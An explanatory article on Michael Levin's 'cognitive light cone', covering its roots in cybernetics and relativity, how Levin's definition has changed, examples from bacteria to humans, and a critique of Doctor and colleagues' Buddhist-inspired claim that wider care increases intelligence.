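# Cognitive light cones: comparing agents by the reach of the goals they can pursue

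## Goals, feedback loops and the borrowed image of a light cone

A cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of the largest goals that an agent can represent and work towards. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, proposed the idea in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) as a way to put very different agents on one diagram. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, including single cells, ant colonies and machines. Levin took the idea of a goal from control engineering and the image of the cone from relativity.

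The proposal addresses the difficulty of comparing the intelligence of agents as different as a bacterium, a dog, an ant colony and a robot. A maze suits animals that walk and a vocabulary test suits people, but neither is much use for a bacterium. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, argues that most measures of intelligence fit one type of subject, usually a familiar animal at a familiar size and speed. Even dogs and octopuses are hard to rank against each other, because they live and behave so differently. Bioengineers have made comparison harder by building things that have no natural relatives, such as "hybrots", in which living brain tissue controls a robotic body. A biologist can at least expect a new fish to behave like a fish, but has no such starting point for a hybrot.

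Doctor and colleagues settle on goal-directed activity as the feature that all these agents share. They grant that one could build a rival framework around another feature, such as information processing. Their choice requires a definition of "goal" under which even a bacterium can have one.

### What control engineers mean by a goal

Levin uses the word "goal" as control engineers do, to mean a state that a system spends energy to reach or keep despite disturbance. The system need not be aware of that state, though in everyday speech a goal is something a person has in mind.

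The standard example is a thermostat, which stores a desired temperature, the set point, and uses a sensor to measure the actual one. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* gives a set point of 22 °C and a room temperature of 18 °C, so the error is 4 °C. The error switches on the heater, which warms the room until the error reaches zero and the heater switches off. Practical controllers tolerate a small gap, and *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* gives the stopping rule as |DT − T| < ΔT, where DT is the desired temperature, T the measured one and ΔT a difference too small to matter. If someone opens a window, the error reappears and the heater comes back on. Levin and his co-authors call the gap between an agent's present state and its set point "stress", without implying that the agent feels anything.

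Psychologists know this cycle as a TOTE loop, for test, operate, test, exit. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made it the central unit of their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. As the history *Information Processing* recounts, they were building towards the hypothesis that the feedback loop is the basic building block of the nervous system. The classic case, in the summary on TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, a University of Geneva teaching page, is hammering a nail:

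- Test: is the nail flush with the surface?
- Operate: if it sticks up, hit it.
- Test again, and go on hitting until it is flush.
- Exit.

The "operate" step contains a smaller loop, in which the carpenter checks whether the hammer is up and raises it if it is not. Loops can therefore nest, with the larger one setting the standard the smaller one must meet. A body made of cells might work the same way.

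Many things, such as a ball dropped into a pit, end up in the same place every time without having a goal in this sense. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts the ball with bacteria, people and organisations, which have to keep using energy to hold a state far from equilibrium. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, set two minimum requirements for intelligence. These are persistence, which means continuing towards a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which includes reaching the goal from different starting points. By their account, a thermostat has both and a chunk of granite has neither.

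This definition is deliberately broad enough to include thermostats, so it easily includes bacteria too. But telling a thermostat from a dog requires a further measure, and Levin proposes the size of their goals.

### Purpose in machines, 1943

The claim that some machines have purposes of their own came out of war work. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Together with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned to purpose in general. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a definite final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because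 although its maker had a purpose, its hands move towards no particular end state.

They explained purpose by negative feedback, in which the error, or gap between the present state and the goal, controls what the object does next. This answered an old objection to teleology, or explanation by ends, which had lost its standing in science largely because it seemed to let a future state cause a present one. In a feedback loop, the cause is the present error, which the system gets by comparing a present measurement with its standard. A torpedo can therefore be both purposeful and fully deterministic.

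Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and organisms, and supported this with a clinical parallel. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, overcorrects, and swings wider each time until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, makes the same growing swings when lifting a glass of water, and spills it. This is only a resemblance, and they presented their conclusion about what the cerebellum does as a conjecture.

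Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to Levin's later diagram when they ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They noted that prediction requires a time axis and at least one axis of space, and that an animal's senses and internal organisation limit how well it can predict. Their scale counts orders of prediction but doesn't include how far away the predicted event is, which a light cone adds.

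### The light cone of relativity

According to relativity, no influence travels faster than light. A snap of the fingers can be drawn as a point on a diagram with time running upwards and space running sideways. Light leaving that point traces two diagonal lines upwards, or a cone if the diagram shows two dimensions of space. The snap can affect the events inside that cone or on its surface. A second cone opens downwards and contains every event that could have affected the snap. An event at distance *d* and time *t* from the snap belongs to one of the cones if *d* ≤ *c*|*t*|, where *c* is the speed of light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so a flare erupting on the Sun at the same moment as a snap on Earth lies outside both cones. Nobody on Earth can see the flare yet, and nothing anyone on Earth does at that moment could have prevented it.

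Levin kept the light cone's axes and the idea of a boundary, but changed what sets the boundary. The speed of light fixes the same physical cone for a bacterium and a person at the same spot, while the cognitive cone varies with the agent. The cognitive cone can also extend beyond the physical one because, as Doctor and colleagues point out, an agent may care about things too distant in space or time to interact with. The name is therefore best understood as an analogy rather than a physical law. In 2019 Levin mentioned further similarities to the diagrams of relativity but left them for later work.

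### The tick and its world

Decades earlier, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll had drawn a different kind of boundary around each animal. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he combined everything an animal perceives with everything it brings about, and called the result the animal's *Umwelt*, or environment. In an older translation of the book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), he asks the reader to imagine a soap bubble around every creature in a meadow.

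His best-known creature is the tick. The female has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. She drops when she senses butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and burrows in; if it is cold, she climbs back up to wait again. She cannot taste, so in experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature. After a single meal of blood, she lays her eggs and dies.

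The tick's climb back up looks much like a TOTE loop, and Levin uses a tick as an example of an agent with a very small cone. But an *Umwelt* covers what an animal can detect and affect, whereas a cone measures how large its goals are. Ticks can survive for years without food, up to eighteen in one famous report, but waiting that long for a smell doesn't require a goal that reaches eighteen years ahead.

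Von Uexküll rejected the theory that living things are machines. He insisted that every animal, and even every cell, contains a subject, which he compared to an engineer. *Mind After Uexküll* notes that he nevertheless has a reputation as a predecessor of cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that Wiener helped to found. Levin's work has something of both, since it treats cells as agents that measure and act, and applies the same description to machines.

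### Learning without a brain

Basal cognition is the study of learning and decision-making in organisms and tissues without brains, and of how these abilities evolved. Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide coined the name in 2018, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*. A common subject is the slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei that can grow to the size of a rug. Researchers put one at one end of a maze and oat flakes at the other. It spread through the passages, found the food, then withdrew from the dead ends and settled along the shortest of four routes.

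A simple algorithm could produce that result, as the magazine acknowledges. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Audrey Dussutour, of France's national research centre, put oatmeal beyond a bridge lined with caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. For days they did not cross. Eventually they did, soon lost the aversion altogether, and still lacked it after a year in suspended animation. Slime moulds have no neurons, yet these ones learned, in the sense that experience changed their behaviour lastingly. The experiment does not show whether they feel anything.

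### When to speak of goals

To answer whether the slime mould really has a goal or only behaves as if it had one, Levin builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of stances, which *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) summarises. One can predict a system from its physics (the physical stance), from what its parts are for (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). In principle, one could predict a chess program's next move from the currents in the chip, and a programmer could work it out from the code, but an opponent does far better by assuming that the program wants to win. For Dennett, success in prediction and explanation justifies such a description.

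Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, turns this into an experimental programme. The researcher tries different ways of changing a system's behaviour to find which allows the most efficient prediction and control. A mechanical clock can be changed only by physical intervention, whereas a dog responds to training and a person to argument. Levin calls this scale "persuadability" and holds that neither what a system is made of nor how it originated determines its place on the scale.

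Biologists commonly distinguish having a goal from acting as if one had it, and Bourrat and Barron are wary because they find Levin's writing unclear about which he means. Levin denies that there is a sharp line between the two and sees only differences in how useful the description is. Bourrat and Barron also note that it is equally legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey and that its goal is to produce offspring, although these goals operate on very different timescales. They set this complication aside, but a measure of goals by their reach in time cannot avoid it, because the same animal could end up with two cones of very different heights.

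### Voltages, junctions and body shapes

Levin came to these ideas by studying how bodies take shape, and explaining them requires some terms from that field. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane because channels and pumps there keep ions (charged atoms) unevenly distributed between inside and outside. Neurons change this voltage quickly to send signals, while in other tissues it changes slowly. Neighbouring cells can connect through gap junctions, which are channels that cells can open or close. Open gap junctions let ions and small molecules pass between the cells' interiors, so a change of voltage in one cell can spread to the next. Biologists call communication by voltage differences bioelectric signalling.

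Target morphology is the body shape that growth and regeneration proceed towards and stop at. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a leg from wherever it was cut, and growth ends when the leg is complete. Levin reads this as a feedback loop in which the complete leg is the set point and the missing part is the error. A leg is far larger than any cell, so on this reading the goal belongs to the cells collectively, and gap junctions help them share it. The reading assumes that the tissue somehow stores the target shape and compares its current shape with it. Regrowth alone cannot establish this, so Levin relies on experiments that alter the electrical signals between cells.

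### Levin's proposal

Levin proposes to compare agents of every kind by the reach, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue. In Doctor and colleagues' examples, a bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it, a dog probably cannot care about something 100 miles away and two months ahead, and a human being can work for ends that lie beyond a human lifetime. Levin thinks that this reach grew when cells joined into bodies and that it shrinks again in cancer. These comparisons depend on identifying a system's goals, and their size, without simply reading them into its behaviour. If researchers can do that, experiments can show whether joined cells pursue larger goals than single cells do, and how far the goals of an ant colony or a robot extend. Such experiments would not settle whether an agent with larger goals cares about beings other than itself, or whether others owe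 it more consideration because its goals are larger.

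## How Michael Levin defines the cognitive light cone

Levin devised the cone in response to a challenge at a conference on diverse forms of intelligence. He recalls in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny, and Mike Levin* that Pranab Das asked the participants for one framework that could cover colonial organisms, cyborgs, software and possible aliens as well as apes and birds. Levin answered by asking what the largest goal is that each being could possibly pursue.

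Levin also uses goals to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Neither a thermometer nor a heater alone has the goal of keeping a room at 22 °C, but the feedback loop they form together does. Levin therefore defines a self as the set of parts that work together towards a goal. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells on its paws touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no cell does both. The memory connecting the lever with the food belongs to the rat as a whole.

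### The diagram of 2019

In Levin's original diagram, time runs up the page and the agent sits at the centre, in the present. The lower half represents the past, as far back as the agent remembers, and the upper half represents the future, as far ahead as it can anticipate. A single horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space, so a point far to the side is something far away in any direction. Levin outlines each agent's "area of concern" and holds that anything outside it is mentally inaccessible to that agent.

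He illustrates the diagram with a tick, a dog and a human being:

- The tick has a very small outline. It senses and acts on what is immediately next to it, with little memory or ability to anticipate.
- The dog's outline reaches well down into the past, because dogs have good memories, but only a little way into the future. Levin thinks nobody could get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks.
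- The human outline is far larger. Levin gives people an average memory of about 100 years and the ability to anticipate decades ahead, and notes that they often try to change things on a planetary scale.

These are illustrations rather than measurements. Levin cites no experiment for the dog's limits, which vary from two weeks in the diagram's caption to a month in the main text and three months on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He calls the diagram "semi-quantitative", and on the podcast he describes the 2019 version as a "1.0" that needs significant improvement.

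Even in this rough form, the diagram is useful because an octopus and a newly built robot fit on the same sheet. It also replaces the question of whether something has a mind with the question of how large its goals are. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) argues that the yes-or-no question has no good answer, because engineers can combine living and artificial parts in any proportion. They could build a person with 5 per cent robotics, a robot with 5 per cent human brain cells, or anything in between, and Levin knows of no convincing place to draw a line along that range.

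The diagram suggests studying an unfamiliar agent by finding out what can cause it stress, by which Levin means a gap between the present state and a set point. His examples include the local concentration of glucose, a limb that is too short, a rival in one's territory, one's own limited lifespan and inequality across the world, each of which requires a larger goal than the one before it.

Levin also uses the cone to explain why people call some events choices and others mechanisms. A knee jerks because something struck it a moment ago, while a student's decision to train as a doctor may depend on a childhood illness and on hopes for the next forty years. Levin suggests that the further the causes of an action extend through space and time, the more an observer gains by treating it as a choice. An agent with a larger cone still obeys the laws of physics, but looking only at what happened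 just beforehand will explain less of what it does.

### From what an agent senses to what it pursues

The definition has changed since 2019. In that year's paper, Levin defined the boundary as the most distant set of events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. He also described it more loosely, as the volume within which an agent can take measurements, exert influence and connect separate events. A reader could easily mistake this looser description for the range over which an agent senses and acts. For example, an animal that steers by the stars responds to light from trillions of kilometres away, but it doesn't try to regulate anything at that distance.

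Levin writes in the 2022 paper that distances on the diagram show the size of the goals an agent can represent and work towards, not how far away it can sense. He calls sensing a "first-order" capacity and the size of goals a "second-order" one. He makes the same point in terms of stress in a recorded talk, *TAME video my recording trimmed*, where he says the outline encloses the states that an agent tries to manage and that stress it when it fails to manage them.

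Later work mostly keeps to this definition. In 2023 Levin described the cone as the scale of the goals that an agent can spend energy pursuing. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* similarly defines it by the limits on the size of goals in space and time. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* applies the idea to a computer model of developing tissue by recording the farthest distance that a simulated cell can use as a set point.

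Doctor and colleagues adopt the new definition in one section of their paper but return to the older wording in the next, where they describe an agent's boundary as enclosing the events it can seek to measure, model and affect. A separate name for the range of sensing, such as "perceptual field", would help to prevent mixing the two definitions. *Collective intelligence* uses that term for the area in space and time that an agent can survey for alternative paths to a goal.

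### A thermostat with a weather forecast

A thermostat that keeps one room at 21 °C shows how much depends on the change. The room loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, which is 10 degrees when it is 11 °C outside.

Now suppose the owner connects the thermostat to a weather service, which forecasts −9 °C in three days. The difference between indoors and outdoors will then be 30 degrees, so the room will lose heat about three times as fast. The thermostat turns the heating up a few hours before the cold arrives, instead of responding late, once the room has cooled. It uses data from weather stations and satellites across a continent, and takes account of an event three days ahead.

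By the 2022 definition, the forecast does not widen this thermostat's cone, which is still a few metres across, because its goal is still to keep one room at 21 °C. The error it corrects is 21 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature of that room. The outdoor temperature affects how much heat the thermostat supplies, but not its goal. If the room stays at 21 °C while the cold front freezes every pipe in the next town, the error is zero. If the diagram showed how far away an agent can gather information, the thermostat's cone would be wider than that of Levin's dog, whose concerns extend about 100 yards.

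The strict version of the 2019 definition gives the same answer, since the thermostat measures the cold front but doesn't try to regulate it. The looser version, which refers to measurement, influence and connecting events, would make the thermostat's light cone look large.

An agent's goals can also reach further than its information. A controller could read a single gas meter but have the goal of keeping a whole district's consumption below a limit for the year. Someone can leave money in trust for unborn great-grandchildren while knowing almost nothing about them.

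A goal's extent in time is harder to settle than its extent in space. When the thermostat heats the room on Wednesday night because of Thursday's cold, one could say that its goal now extends to Thursday, or that it has the same standing goal as before, "21 °C at every moment", and has become better at meeting it. Either description fits Levin's definitions. His 2022 diagram still uses memory and prediction to set the outline's extent in time, although both, like sensing, are abilities that serve a goal. Because no agent can work to change the past, the lower half of the diagram can show at most how far back the information that shapes an agent's goals comes from. The move from sensing to goals is therefore more complete on the horizontal axis, which shows space, than on the vertical axis, which shows time.

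### A bacterium, a salamander's leg and a human being

Levin has given approximate figures for some of his examples. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he says a bacterium is concerned with the sugar concentration within 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre), with about 20 minutes of memory and 10 minutes of anticipation. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) give similar orders of magnitude for single cells in general, with goals that span micrometres of space and minutes of time. They also say that a cell can influence its surroundings over a few millimetres by moving and releasing chemicals. That is hundreds of times further than 10 micrometres, so even a single cell can act over a much larger area than its goals cover.

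The tissue that regrows a salamander's leg has a much larger goal, if Levin is right that the cells collectively pursue a complete leg. The goal is as long as the leg, so it spans centimetres rather than micrometres. Its extent in time is less certain. Levin mentions an experiment in which 24 hours' exposure to a mixture of chemicals triggered 11 months of limb growth. Salamanders regrow their legs without such a trigger, but the experiment gives an idea of how long tissue can keep growing towards a large structure.

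The tissue may take 11 months to finish the work without anticipating anything that far ahead. A feedback loop can work for a long time by correcting whatever error remains at each moment, just as a thermostat can run for twenty years without predicting future temperatures. To show that the goal itself extends 11 months ahead, researchers would need evidence that the tissue acts now to prepare for conditions it will meet later.

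Evidence of long-range goals is much better for humans, because people can say what they are planning. Pezzulo and Levin compare a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person, who can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. Levin's own examples include world peace 100 years after one's death and distress that the Sun will eventually burn out.

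| Agent | Approximate size of the largest goal | Memory | Reach into the future | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10 micrometres around it | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Thoughtforms Life Podcast |
| Limb tissue | One limb (centimetres) | The stored shape of the limb; no duration given | Up to 11 months of growth, not necessarily anticipated | Levin |
| Human being | The planet, sometimes beyond | About 100 years | Decades, or a century beyond the person's death | Levin; Thoughtforms Life Podcast |

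No ordinary drawing could show all three to scale. The Earth's radius is about 600 billion times 10 micrometres, and a century is about five million times 10 minutes. If the bacterium's goal were one millimetre wide on the page, the human one would extend past the Moon. Levin's outlines can therefore show which of two agents has the larger goals, but not how much larger they are.

Levin points out that a fish can usually succeed at the goal of surviving, because it looks only a short time ahead. People can look beyond their own lifespans, so they can work out that they will eventually fail at this goal. He thinks this may give humans a unique reason to put other goals ahead of staying alive.

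### Where the comparison with physics fails

A physical light cone starts as a point and widens with distance from the present. Light that leaves a dog now will be about 180 billion kilometres away in a week.

Levin's shape, by contrast, is widest in the present in the 2022 diagram and narrows towards both past and future, so it looks more like two cones joined at their bases. Levin gives no equation for it, but a simple version would be *r* = *R*(1 − |*t*|/*H*), where *r* is the radius at a time *t* before or after the present, *R* is the agent's reach in the present and *H* is how far it can look forward or back. If a dog had a reach of 100 yards and a horizon of 14 days, its radius would be 50 yards at one week from the present and zero at two weeks.

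The difference arises because light has more time to spread as the interval grows, whereas memories become less reliable and predictions less accurate. This explanation does not fit the 2022 definition well, because the diagram is supposed to show how large a goal is, while reliability affects how well an agent can pursue it. Someone working for stable food prices across the world in 2100 has a planet-wide goal for that year, however uncertain the result. If the outline showed only the size of goals, it would often have to stay wide, or even widen, towards the future.

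John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested in his conversation with Levin that a cone has at least two properties, "reach" and "clarity", where clarity is how well the agent can grasp what falls inside it. A diagram could show reach as width and clarity as shading, so the person planning for 2100 would have a wide but faint region at the top. Vervaeke also thinks that the further ahead an agent looks, the more possibilities it has to consider, and the harder it becomes to pick out the ones that matter.

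A physical light cone also has an exact edge, whereas Doctor and colleagues treat their cones as clouds of probability. They draw separate cones for what an agent cares about and what it can physically reach. Levin proposed a counterpart to the speed of light called the maximum cognitive rate, which is the speed at which information travels across an agent's body. This rate may limit how quickly the body can act as a unit, but it doesn't fix the size of the agent's goals, since someone's nerves carry signals no faster when they plan for the next century than when they plan lunch.

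Levin explains that he chose the name because an agent cannot use anything outside its boundary as a set point. The analogy with light cones in physics extends only to this idea of a region that is closed to an agent.

### More than two dimensions

Levin allowed for axes other than space and time. When a listener at his recorded talk asked about an agent's awareness of its own interior, he replied that people could add more axes if they wanted, and that a six-dimensional version would be "no problem".

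Pezzulo and Levin make this part of the definition. They call the drawing with two axes a useful approximation to something with many dimensions. These include:

- how far the agent's control extends in space
- how far its memory and anticipation extend in time
- how large and complex its goals are
- how many different means it has of reaching them
- how complex its problems are
- which other beings fall within its "radius of care".

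The dimensions are related but do not have to increase together. A honey bee, in their example, can navigate to goals over a relatively large area but may have little depth in time. An animal that stays in one small patch but prepares for the winter covers less space and more time. Neither cone is simply larger than the other, so ranking agents is less straightforward than the 2019 drawing suggests.

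The longer list also includes some things that Levin had earlier kept separate. The extent of an agent's control is close to the acting range that he excluded in 2022. The variety of its means is closer to what he then called intelligence, which he illustrated with a dog separated from its goal by a fence. To get around the fence, the dog must first move away from the goal. Its ability to do so shows skill in reaching the goal but doesn't change the goal's size. An agent can have either a large goal or a good method without the other.

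Pezzulo and Levin nevertheless say that the cone is designed to represent the size of goals. Their paper thus uses the term both narrowly, for the extent of an agent's largest goals, and broadly, for most of what makes an agent capable. Only the narrow sense lets someone place a bacterium and a human on the same diagram without first deciding how to weigh half a dozen abilities against each other.

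Another reason for extra dimensions is that Levin holds that living things pursue goals in "spaces" other than the one they move through, such as the range of possible body shapes or patterns of gene activity. In his talk he describes a bacterium that needs more sugar. It can swim to a place with more sugar, or it can switch on a different enzyme and digest another sugar that is already nearby. A biologist would distinguish movement from gene regulation here, but Levin suspects that the bacterium may not, a point he credits to Chris Fields. A change in gene activity cannot be measured in micrometres as swimming can, so Pezzulo and Levin allow the size of a goal to be its size in one of these other spaces. They do not say how to compare that size with a distance in metres.

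### Selves inside selves

In the 2019 paper, Levin proposes that a swarm, the animals in it, their organs, their cells and even the chemical networks inside the cells can each be a self with its own cone. The cones overlap because the same matter belongs to several agents at once. For example, a liver cell can regulate its own chemistry and contribute to the liver's work while the person it belongs to plans a holiday.

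These selves may cooperate or compete, since their goals can differ. According to Levin, the larger self usually gets the smaller ones to serve its goal by changing the conditions they act under. Each part then does what is easiest locally, without understanding the larger goal. An observer who looked closely enough would see only parts following physical and chemical gradients, but in Levin's view the larger goal is still there because it helped shape those gradients.

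In Levin's everyday example, someone who wants to eat less locks the refrigerator in the evening and hides the key, expecting to want food immediately at midnight but be too lazy to search for the key. Levin treats this "midnight self" as an agent with a shorter cone. The evening self only has to make the snack harder to get, rather than persuade the midnight self about long-term health.

A collection of parts does not automatically form a larger self. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin contrasts a living body with a rock made of pebbles. The rock can do nothing that the pebbles could not, whereas the body pursues larger goals than its cells do. He thinks the difference depends on how the parts share information. If they share too little, they remain separate agents, but if they share everything, they become what he calls a "homogenous soup", without the specialised parts a complex agent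 needs. A larger self therefore needs signals that pass selectively between its parts.

To work out which selves are present, Levin says, observers form hypotheses about what a system is trying to do. Each cone is such a hypothesis, and experiments can show whether it is useful. He says that scientists, parasites, predators and members of the same species all make these hypotheses, and that an advanced agent also makes them about itself. He does not believe there is one correct level at which to describe a living thing. For example, a doctor treating a tumour and a friend offering advice may both be right to look for goals at different scales in the same body.

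### Cones that grow and shrink

Because a self is whatever set of parts is working towards a goal, its cone can change when those parts reorganise. An animal, for example, begins as a fertilised egg, with goals on the scale of one cell. Its cells then multiply and build organs, which Levin counts as a goal on the scale of a body. Later the animal moves about and pursues goals in the world around it. Levin describes these as successive cones within one lifetime. A genome therefore corresponds to a collection of possible shapes on the diagram, and the outline drawn for a species shows only one stage or one individual.

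Levin presumes that the range of possible cones has expanded over the course of evolution, with occasional leaps when a new kind of body appeared, but he adds that some lineages can lose reach, either permanently or at certain stages of life. Pezzulo and Levin add that narrowing one's scope can be an intelligent response to changed circumstances. They also note that groups can break up or fall into conflict, so their cones may fragment or become incompatible.

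Levin's framework sets no upper limit on the size of a cone. He doubts that the human cone is the largest possible, and expects that engineering or changes to the human body will eventually produce larger ones. Law and psychology already have the idea of diminished capacity, for people who are less able than most to understand or control what they do. Levin suggests that people should also think about "increased capacity", and asks what a being with a much larger cone than a typical human's would be like. He suggests that such a being could be directly concerned with the individual welfare of an enormous number of others.

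A cone can have no upper limit without being infinite. Doctor and colleagues hold that goals cease to exist both when the cone shrinks to a point and when it extends over every possible state.

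## The view that wider care makes an agent more intelligent

The size of an agent's goals doesn't show whom they benefit, so a plan to feed a continent and a plan to conquer it could have the same outline on Levin's diagram. In 2022 Levin and four co-authors, led by Thomas Doctor of the Centre for Buddhist Studies in Kathmandu, argued that the two plans are not equal, because an agent that takes on the troubles of others widens its cone and becomes more intelligent. They apply this idea to cells, people and machines, and recommend it as a principle for designing AI.

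### From stress to intelligence

The argument rests largely on definitions, and goes as follows:

1. Stress, the gap between an agent's present state and its best state, keeps the agent working.
2. Care is concern to relieve stress.
3. Intelligence is the degree of an agent's capacity to identify such relief and seek it.
4. Every agent works to relieve its own stress. Some also detect the stress of others and make relieving it a goal.
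5. More states of the world can now move such an agent to act, so its cone is larger.
6. What an agent can care about is a central factor in how intelligent it is, so its intelligence grows too.

Doctor and colleagues think the fourth step needs little new machinery, because an agent already has sensors that measure its own condition and only has to turn some of them outwards. Their biological model is a group of cells joined by gap junctions. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours with nothing to mark which cell was injured, so each cell responds as though the injury were its own. The cells are as selfish as before, but they cooperate because the self they serve now includes their neighbours.

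They also expect the process to reinforce itself. An agent that recognises more agents around it finds more stress to relieve. Relieving that stress requires more intelligence, which helps the agent recognise still more agents.

The Buddhist part of the argument starts from the word *duḥkha*, which translators usually render as "suffering". Doctor and colleagues prefer "stress", because *duḥkha* describes a dissatisfaction that keeps beings striving, much as an error drives a feedback loop. This translation makes the Buddhist and technical vocabularies fit, but it leaves out craving. Only beings that crave have *duḥkha*, whereas a thermostat in a cold room has stress in the technical sense without craving anything. A reader commenting on a later essay by Sullberg, a systems designer, in *Engineering Compassion* similarly objected that compassion in Buddhism is first of all an intention, and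 that the engineering project has little to do with Buddhist teaching.

### Two cones and a game of chess

Doctor and colleagues draw two cones on one diagram. The Care light cone contains the states that an agent cares about at a given moment, and the physical light cone contains the states it can physically reach from where it is. The Care cone can have shapes other than a diamond. They sketch a "futurist" who cares mainly about a few complicated futures, a "historian" focused on the past, and a "chauvinist" who relies on a one-sided story about the distant past to settle most questions about the future.

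Their worked example is an agent that only plays chess. Each point on its diagram is a board position, and the physical cone contains every position that legal moves can still produce. One case involves a ladder mate, in which two rooks, or a rook and a queen, drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. A player who has lost those pieces may still long for a ladder mate.

| | The player cares about it | The player does not care about it |
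|---|---|---|
| Legal moves can reach it | A checkmate a few moves away | A position too many moves ahead for the player to consider |
| Legal moves cannot reach it | A ladder mate after losing the rooks and queen | The opening position, once a pawn has moved |

In the top right-hand cell, Doctor and colleagues put distant positions outside the Care cone because the player cannot read far enough ahead to find them. But a beginner and a grandmaster both want checkmate; they differ in how well they can calculate a route to it. Levin had earlier treated that kind of skill as separate from the size of a goal, when he described a dog finding its way around a fence. If "caring about" a position means being able to calculate it, then a player who cares about more positions is a better player by definition. The example therefore does not show that concern for others improves anyone's play.

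Chess also illustrates a problem with ranking agents by a single size. Doctor and colleagues point out that player A may regularly beat B, and B may regularly beat C, without A regularly beating C. They mention that Mikhail Tal won two games and lost nine against Boris Spassky between 1954 and 1965, then won five and lost none. This example shows two players changing over time rather than a three-way cycle, but the general point is sound. If the better player depends on the opponent, a single number for each player, such as the size of a cone, cannot predict who will win.

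### The Bodhisattva vow

In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a Bodhisattva is someone who has accepted responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings, everywhere and at all times. The path begins with a vow, which Doctor and colleagues give as "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". Awakening here includes omniscience, because helping every being requires knowing what each one needs.

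The vow goes together with what Buddhists call no-self, the view that no single, lasting self owns a person's thoughts and controls their actions. Someone who grasps this still sees individuals, but no longer has a reason to give themselves special attention. The care they used to reserve for themselves then extends just as strongly to everyone. Doctor and colleagues think this matches Levin's picture of a self as a changeable set of parts working towards a goal.

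To show how the vow changes the diagram, they imagine a person who has studied distant galaxies to prepare for space travel many generations from now. That person's Care cone is enormous but finite. Taking the vow makes it infinite, because the vow's wording includes every being, place and time. The cone also extends into the past, since changing things skilfully requires understanding how they came about.

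The person's body, lifespan and abilities stay as they were, and Doctor and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to feel their boundaries dissolve during the ceremony. They therefore draw a finite physical cone inside an infinite Care region that fills the whole diagram. They consider both necessary, because the cone alone would depict an ordinary human being and the Care region alone would depict a perfect being outside any particular circumstances.

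Buddhist tradition calls the vow "the root of omniscience", and Doctor and colleagues ask why a promise to be good should affect knowledge. They answer that care translates into intelligence, so unlimited care leads to unlimited intelligence. In their view, an agent with a larger cone also has more problems to solve, so greater intelligence never ends stress, and anyone who takes the vow must gladly accept endless work.

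### Whether a commitment enlarges a capacity

A small machine shows where the argument is weakest. Suppose a thermostat keeps one flat at 21 °C, and its owner adds a sensor in the flat next door. The thermostat now tries to reduce the sum of two errors:

*E* = |21 − *T*₁| + |21 − *T*₂|

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures of the two flats. If the first flat is at 21 °C and the neighbour's is at 15 °C, the sensor raises the total error from 0 to 6. One of the thermostat's sensors has turned outwards, as the argument requires, and its Care cone now takes in a second home. But its only heater is in the first flat, so the error stays at 6. The thermostat has more stress and more care, in the technical senses, and exactly the same capacity to find relief. By the third definition above, its intelligence has not changed.

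The vow raises a further difficulty, because Levin's cone shows the largest goals an agent *can* pursue, whether or not it pursues them. Someone who sincerely takes the vow could presumably have adopted its goal the day before. The vow changes which goal the person pursues, but not the largest one they could pursue, so Levin's cone stays the same size. Only the Care cone grows, because it shows what the agent cares about at a particular time. Doctor and colleagues switch between the two cones when they conclude that a commitment makes an agent's sphere of "measurement and activity" infinite, since promising to help every being in the universe doesn't enable a person to measure any more of it.

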